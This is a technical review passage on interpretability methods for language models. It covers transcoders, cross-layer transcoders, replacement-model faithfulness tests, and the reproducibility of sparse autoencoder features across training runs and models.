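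In Gemma 2 2B, the share of features inherited only from the incoming stream began to rise around layer 16, and after layer 18 the MLP blocks introduced fewer new features. Laptev and colleagues also tested the links between features by removing a feature's predecessor and checking whether the feature still fired. Removing the closest match switched the feature off considerably more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

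## Can a layer's computation be rewritten in features, and does the rewritten layer work the same way?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe an MLP block's update only after the block has computed it. Suppose a block turns every number into its absolute value. Given the output 3, an SAE returns something close to 3, whether the block's input was 3 or −3. This description may be accurate, but it doesn't show how the block computed the output from the input. To rewrite the block, we need a function that takes the block's input and produces its output.

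Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that modelling a layer's computation with features carries a risk that modelling its activations does not. Features that model activations are "just a basis" for them. If these features are interpretable and reconstruct the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain, even if they are awkward for understanding later steps. But a layer rewritten in features can have interpretable features and low error while computing its outputs differently from the original, so it may behave differently on inputs unlike those we tested.

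### Transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that reads a block's input and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the method for MLP blocks in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Their transcoder has almost the same form as a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, but training compares its result T(x) with the block's output instead of with the input x:

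‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

Predicting a layer's output makes it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. An SAE feature before an MLP block affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. An experiment on one text might show that an early feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it would not show whether Polish surnames always activate that later feature or whether English surnames would too.

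A transcoder replaces those neurons. If an earlier feature has coefficient f and direction d, and a later feature has encoder row w, the earlier one contributes

f × (d · w)

to the later one's score through the residual stream, leaving normalisation aside. With f = 5, d = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), the contribution is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Only f depends on the text, and the dot product d · w is fixed once training ends. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore study some features without looking at any text. They multiplied one GPT-2 feature's encoder row by the embedding of every token, and the highest scores went to fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish surnames.

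These fixed connections can mislead too, because they also link features that never fire on the same text. Anthropic researchers found that many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games came from unrelated features. Weighting each connection by how often its two features fire together removed many of these connections but made the ranking depend heavily on the co-firing statistics.

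Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from Pythia 410M, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and loss, though the researchers tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders.

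*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a more direct check, using a model designed so that each MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. A transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the outputs, and the average cosine between each true vector and its closest learned vector was 53% higher. Access to the MLP's input evidently helps recover the true vectors, at least when each output is a sum of only a few of them.

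### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a new copy of the feature every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid these copies with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP updates of that layer and all later ones. If x_l is the stream at layer l and y_l is the true MLP update there, the coefficients and the predicted update are

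f_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) f_1 + D_(2→l) f_2 + … + D_(l→l) f_l

Here E_l is the encoder for layer l, and D_(k→l) is the decoder with which layer k's features write to layer l. Training minimises the squared errors ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty of

λ tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · f_i)

for each feature i, where ‖D_i‖ is the length of all that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than an L1 penalty does.

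Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this chain to features at layer 1, which makes the explanation far easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The CLT does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that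 if the original model works this way, the CLT's simpler explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

### Replacing every MLP block

A CLT's predictions can replace every MLP update when the model runs. Attention works as usual, and each encoder reads the stream produced by the replacement model, so errors compound as they do with several SAEs. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

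Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with a probability below 80%, to exclude trivial tokens. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. However, matching the top token is an easy standard, because the top token can match even when all the other probabilities are wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement.

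*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure for a different set-up. Its replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's prompts. The two percentages are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and the same treatment of reconstruction errors.

### Exact agreement by construction

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues use a different object, the local replacement model, which they build afresh for each prompt:

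1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers its normalisers divide by, and every MLP update.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the CLT.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisers' divisors at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token, add the difference between the true MLP update and the CLT's prediction.

If the true update is (3, 0) and the CLT predicts (2.5, 0.4), step 4 adds (0.5, −0.4). Every activation and output probability then matches the original exactly, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.

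Neither figure is evidence that the two models work alike. A CLT with random weights would score just as well, because step 4 corrects whatever the CLT gets wrong. A CLT that always predicted zero would also score just as well, since the correction would then be the whole update.

In the local model, with attention and normalisation frozen, each feature's score is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms, plus any fixed bias. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens and how much starts at error terms, which are unexplained. For one representative prompt, the tokens' share was 61% with the CLT and 37% with separate transcoders.

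On some prompts, the graph is mostly error. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely error, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention also hides part of the computation. The model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

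### Perturbing both models

If two models agree on a prompt by construction, we can still change something and see whether they respond alike. The test goes as follows. Add the same small vector to the stream in both models, at one layer and one token, and run the remaining layers. At each later layer, subtract the activation from the unperturbed run. This leaves the change δ in the original model and the change δ̂ in the local replacement model, which we can compare with

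cos(δ, δ̂) and ‖δ − δ̂‖² / ‖δ‖²

The error terms stay at their recorded values, so they cancel in the subtraction. A CLT that always predicted zero would now do badly, because its MLP updates would never change.

One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the cosine is roughly 0.6 to 0.8. By the formula given earlier, the squared error at a cosine of 0.8 is at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so nearly all of the 0.4 comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

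The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Predictions of the change's direction got gradually worse, and predictions of its size could be badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisers cause the errors in size, which seems plausible because a working normaliser divides out extra length and a frozen one does not. They describe their predictions as reasonably good after a few layers and much worse after many.

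These tests froze attention in both models, which makes agreement easier to achieve. When the whole stream is compared, some agreement is also automatic, because the stream carries the added vector forward in both models. Separate transcoders gave broadly similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer later, but in the largest set it accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

Other experiments check individual links between features. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. They note that when attention is frozen, direct effects between two features are almost certain to agree with the graph. The real test is whether the effect reaches a third feature and the output.

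Changing features in the original model sometimes has the effect that the rewritten computation predicts. On the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to compute the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately. When the researchers reversed the features for the final digit 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the rough size of the sum but using the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that this pattern would predict.

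Such experiments leave the researcher many choices. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero before the output changed noticeably.

The effect of steering also depends on the choice of transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied one steering protocol to several open models with different cross-layer transcoders. The factor by which steering raised the probability of the intended result ranged from 3.8 to around 10 million, and it depended more on the transcoder than on the model. Even after a large increase, the intended result can remain very unlikely. In one case, a 157-fold increase brought its probability to only 0.0000045.

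### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can have a low error and the wrong mechanism. The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which two neurons per number can do exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most numbers in each input are zero, and the rest are anywhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs easily learns the right solution, which has one feature for each number's positive values and another for its negative values.

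Olah then made one input appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. It was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The correct solution needs three active features for p. A single feature that recognises p and outputs p needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The transcoder duly learned a feature that added

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they no longer fired on p. The original layer treats p like any other input. The transcoder had memorised something that the model it was imitating had not.

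We can see the consequence with λ = 1 and b = 2, looking only at the first three numbers and assuming that the other features stay off:

| | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output for (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output for (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| Change | (−0.1, 0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) |

The transcoder's output is exactly right on the repeated input, and on the second input it still has a cosine of 0.999 with the correct output. The perturbation test shows a much larger error because it compares the changes in output between the two inputs. The transcoder's change has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true change, and the squared error in the change is twice the squared length of the true change.

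Memorisation requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and in Olah's experiments their product determined whether it happened. Olah calls the results very preliminary, and it is unclear how far they apply to language models. A transcoder's computation can also differ only so much from the original model's, because it has to predict the true activations after every step. Similarly, a sorting program that must match another program's memory after each operation probably has to be the same program. But the toy model shows that the computation can still differ within a single step.

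### Matching the Jacobian

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes when we slightly change each input. At p, the original layer's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. With the memorising feature, every entry is one. Olah adds a penalty on the difference:

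‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

where the squared length of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Computing both matrices in full for every token would be extremely expensive. Instead, one can multiply each by a random vector v and penalise ‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖², which gives the same answer on average up to a constant factor and costs much less.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah sees two problems with relying on it. First, a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have very large weights but barely fire, which correct the Jacobian without doing much else. Second, an exact match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons shared with other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small by-products of sharing, which a good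 explanation should leave out.

In real transcoders the match is poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, flattened the Jacobians of the MLP block and the transcoder into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between them. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B it was about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron in the original block. Those features alone scored about 0.3, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

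The neuron copies can strongly affect the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The role of the other features is less certain. Some have clear meanings that no single neuron has, such as a particular two-word phrase, but they don't seem to describe how the block responds to small changes. Given Olah's point about superposition, we should expect a score well below 1, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions, but 0.3 is still low for something meant to replace the block.

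They also tried a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons and corrects the result with one trained matrix. Its reconstruction error was substantially higher than the transcoders', but it changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the matrix's training took KL divergence into account. Still, it suggests that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without helping to preserve the model's predictions.

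### Shortcuts past intermediate steps

The loss used to train cross-layer transcoders can also lead them to skip steps in the original model's computation. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the four vectors joined end to end have length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. The single feature therefore gets a smaller penalty, and the tanh in the loss widens the gap because it levels off. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the results of later layers adds little to the penalty, even when the original model computes those results in several steps.

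Researchers tested this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever using a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer kept the two steps apart.

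One objection is that a shortcut does little harm if it gives the right answer everywhere, and that the researchers should have looked for inputs on which it fails. Such inputs are easy to construct for a simple version of the shortcut, in which four features produce the final answer, one for each combination that should give 1. One of these features could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). When a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network has e = 2 and returns 1, but all four shortcut features are zero.

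The researchers replied that this would support their case, but that agreement on every input would not refute it, since different methods can give the same answers. Such agreement is enough for predicting behaviour on new inputs, but not for checking whether a model really carries out an intermediate calculation.

The evidence from language models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small, the first layer had over three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers.

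The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma continues a memorised software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The CLT showed something closer to pure recall. Sceptics replied that the CLT may just have missed one feature. Since the true computation is unknown, we can't rule out that the CLT was right and the separate transcoders showed steps the model doesn't take.

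Shabalin and Piotrowski report some preliminary evidence that supports the critics. In two public CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

One fix is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that a feature that writes to four layers is penalised as much as four separate features. One person who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

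*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* trains a replacement for Pythia 70M in which each feature depends on a limited set of earlier ones. The replacement uses only attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original, so it could learn entirely different mechanisms. To discourage this, training also runs the same dictionaries on the original model's activations and keeps the two sets of results close. Errors still compounded from layer to layer, even when every connection was allowed.

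### Decomposing the weights instead

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces a transcoder's single output directions with many full linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time, and reports better accuracy than transcoders at the same sparsity. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related design from Anthropic in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Both designs still fit a new function to the block's inputs and outputs, so better accuracy doesn't show whether the new function uses the same mechanism as the block.

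*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of matrices that each read one direction and write one direction, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates which of these matrices the model needs for each token. The matrices it marks as unnecessary must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's predictions.

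The unnecessary pieces must be removable in any combination because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing only one does. A test that removes all the unnecessary pieces at once would wrongly treat both as irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search during training for the removals that do the most damage.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 usable pieces, with an average of 205 needed per token. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 with random partial removals, and to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, when they kept only the pieces marked as needed. The decomposition held up less well when they searched for harmful removals. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, although the researchers doubt that complete robustness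 would be desirable.

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, their method raised the loss less than transcoders or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity. But they had trained their method on the model's predictions and the transcoders on each layer's output. When the training objectives matched, their method no longer did better in every comparison, though it did better when the test differed from the training objective.

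### Rewriting a layer in words

Even a faithful transcoder still explains a layer in terms of vectors. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether written descriptions of the features could replace the transcoder. The experiment used the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M and a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, plus an extra linear path from input to output.

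A language model first wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Llama 3 8B then used the description to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the feature should fire on the last token of a piece of text. These estimates replaced the encoder, while the decoder stayed the same. Testing all the features on 10,000 texts required about 327 million estimates.

The raw estimates were far too high, and with them the model predicted about as badly as one that had barely begun training. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled each feature's estimates to match the distribution of its true coefficients, which set most of them to zero. With every feature rewritten, the loss was still about the same as when they replaced the MLP block's output with zeros. In both cases the model did roughly as well as a version of Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data. The transcoder alone had already reduced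 performance to that of a version trained on 25%. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

The main problem was that the estimates marked too many inactive features as active. They ruled out only about 80% of the inactive features, which left more than 6,500 false positives among the 32,768 features. Even ruling out 99% would have left over 300, ten times the number of features that should be active. Rescaling removed most of the false positives but also many features that really were active.

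Part of the damage may come from the rescaling, which Paulo and Belrose could fit on only 10,000 texts because the estimates take so much compute. Descriptions that scored higher on the usual test of interpretability led to better estimates, but a description can score well on that test and still be much too vague to pick out 32 features from 32,768. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar features, so that each description also covers when its feature is inactive.

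## Do learned dictionaries find the features the model uses?

If a model computes with a definite set of features and dictionary learning finds them, two dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should contain the same directions. A match wouldn't prove the directions are right, because both dictionaries could contain the same errors. But if the directions differ, either at least one dictionary is missing something or the activations have more than one good description.

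### How much agreement to expect by chance

The usual measure of agreement is mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each of the m directions dᵢ in one dictionary, we find the highest cosine similarity it has with any direction d′ⱼ in the other, and then average:

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

Even two random dictionaries score above zero, because each direction gets to pick its best match from many candidates. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of m such cosines is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so the chance level is about

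√(2 ln m / d)

For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, which is slightly high; the true figure is closer to 0.15. The same number of directions in 128 dimensions would give about 0.4. The level also rises if both dictionaries' directions are concentrated in the same part of the space, because they then effectively occupy fewer dimensions.

Many studies count two features as the same if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. That is far above chance, but it allows the directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart, so the criterion is fairly loose.

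### Same activations, different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 directions and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They paired the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 directions trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

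With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. This share was still falling slowly as more SAEs were added, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. Unmatched features had lower interpretability scores on average, though some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in another SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful.

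Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or used more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 directions. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% did.

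| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionary here is also the least accurate, so neither number is enough to choose a design.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope suite started from the same random seed. They think Balagansky and colleagues' success in matching features between layers probably depended on this.

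### Reconstruction settles first

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks agreement between dictionaries from different runs during training, using a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass over the data, when agreement was still no better than chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to an MMCS of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level. In Pythia 410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance with enough training.

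An early measurement can also be misleadingly high. When Liu restarted dead features during training, a common way to revive them, MMCS jumped to 0.888 by the tenth pass but later fell below the level reached without restarts.

A training run in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests why reconstruction settles so early. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The encoder had apparently learned to pick useful combinations of nearly random directions. Improving the directions then reduces the error only a little, so training improves them slowly.

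More training makes features more stable, but probably only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that measures of when features fire and of their effects improve more slowly than agreement between their directions.

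### Unstable features in a stable subspace

When a feature does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may fail to represent that part of the activation, or it may represent it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to find out which of these happens.

The unstable features of each run had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. So the unstable features seem to occupy roughly the same subspace in each run, but divide it up differently. This subspace is large, since 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is over 450.

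They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. Crowding into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though language models can have other causes, such as massive activations.

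Unstable features contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, and still did much less damage to both. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable features, which more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

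Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. A dictionary can therefore be made more stable without losing much accuracy, at least when there is enough compute for several training runs.

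### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a larger dictionary only adds features to those in a smaller one. They took eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions, and inserted features from one into another.

Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so these features held information the smaller SAE had missed. Adding features with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same content twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's matching features with them fixed this.

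The larger dictionaries also merge features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions to see whether each was a sparse sum of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A large dictionary would learn such a feature because training favours sparsity, and describing Einstein with one active feature is sparser than using several, even if the model represents the parts separately.

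Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to find one correct list of features, and that people should choose a size to suit the task. The evidence supports this, but such a list may still exist, since the merging could come entirely from how we train SAEs.

### Do separately trained models share a basis?

Each comparison so far has used the activations of one model. Models from different training runs may have activations in different bases, because the architecture doesn't favor particular directions in the residual stream. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* with two-layer transformers of about 104,000 parameters that check brackets, and with nine versions of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds.

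An SAE trained on one Pythia model failed badly on the others. From the third layer onwards, it reconstructed their activations worse than always returning the average would. McCann then ran two models on the same text and looked for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

Σ‖Qx′ − x‖²

where x and x′ are the two models' activations for the same token, after subtracting each model's mean. This is called Procrustes alignment. With the second model's activations rotated by Q, the first model's SAE explained 85–99% of their variance.

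McCann argues that Q is a completely random rotation. Its distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32. The distance alone is weak evidence, because turning every pair of coordinates by 90 degrees gives exactly 32. But the eigenvalues of Q were also spread as they would be for a random rotation.

In the bracket models, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance of rotated activations, but it also explained 94–98% for random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Most of the improvement from rotation could therefore come from aligning the directions with the most variance. Comparing how features fire is a stricter test. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's coefficients on the two models' activations from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. The rotation clearly captures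 something the models share, but many individual features still match poorly.

McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that, without any rotation, their feature directions had an MMCS of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. This is puzzling because the score should be near chance, about 0.18 for dictionaries of this size, if the second model's features were randomly rotated copies of the first's. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated bases. But a decoder has to produce vectors in its own model's basis, so a random rotation should change its directions too.

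The SAEs may have agreed because they started from the same random directions and neither dictionary moved far from them. McCann doesn't specify whether the starting directions were the same, but the SAEs trained on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, whereas other studies use hundreds of millions or billions. This guess would be easy to check by starting the SAEs from different seeds and comparing their directions both before and after applying Q.

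Both models are tiny by current standards. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that a pair of models with over 10 billion parameters would refute the claim if rotation failed to improve reconstruction. This test is rather easy to pass, because aligning only the largest directions would count as an improvement.

### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the true features by training it on artificial activations made from features they chose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of directions and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered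 only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes) recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

This test is hard because 20 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another. By a rough calculation, even an encoder that used the true directions would give dozens of inactive features a higher score than a typical active one. Still, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so an SAE can learn such a dictionary.

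Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the difficulty, which helps explain why earlier tests of this kind disagreed. They generated activations in 768 dimensions with about 60 active features each. The table shows the average cosine between true and learned directions, paired one to one, when every feature is equally common:

| True features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
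| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

With four times as many features as dimensions, both designs recovered the features. With sixteen times as many, TopK did barely better than chance, although it still explained 40% of the variance. Unequal feature frequencies made recovery even harder. We don't know where real activations fall in this range, so results on artificial data don't settle how well SAEs work on a language model.

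### Random dictionaries on a real model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real activations. One variant froze the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder, and another froze the encoder's rows instead. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each feature direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 directions and an L0 of 160. "Editing" measures how well one can change a single fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts.

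| SAE | Variance explained | Top-1 probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen features also scored 0.88 for interpretability, almost the same as the trained SAE's 0.90. The paper concludes that high scores on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It presents this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

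Across layers and models, trained SAEs still explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing. At layer 19 of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the editing scores there are of little use for comparing them.

The soft-frozen decoder's features could also have moved a long way from their random starting directions towards the true features. If r is a starting direction and t is a true feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6t stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with t, compared with about 0.1 by chance for a dictionary of this size.

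The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner comparison. It lost a third of the variance explained but almost no probing accuracy. This makes sense because probing depends only on when features fire, which the trained encoder controls. Some of the 73,728 features will also track almost any concept by luck.

Reproducibility is better than description scores at detecting meaningless features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

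### A language model with known features

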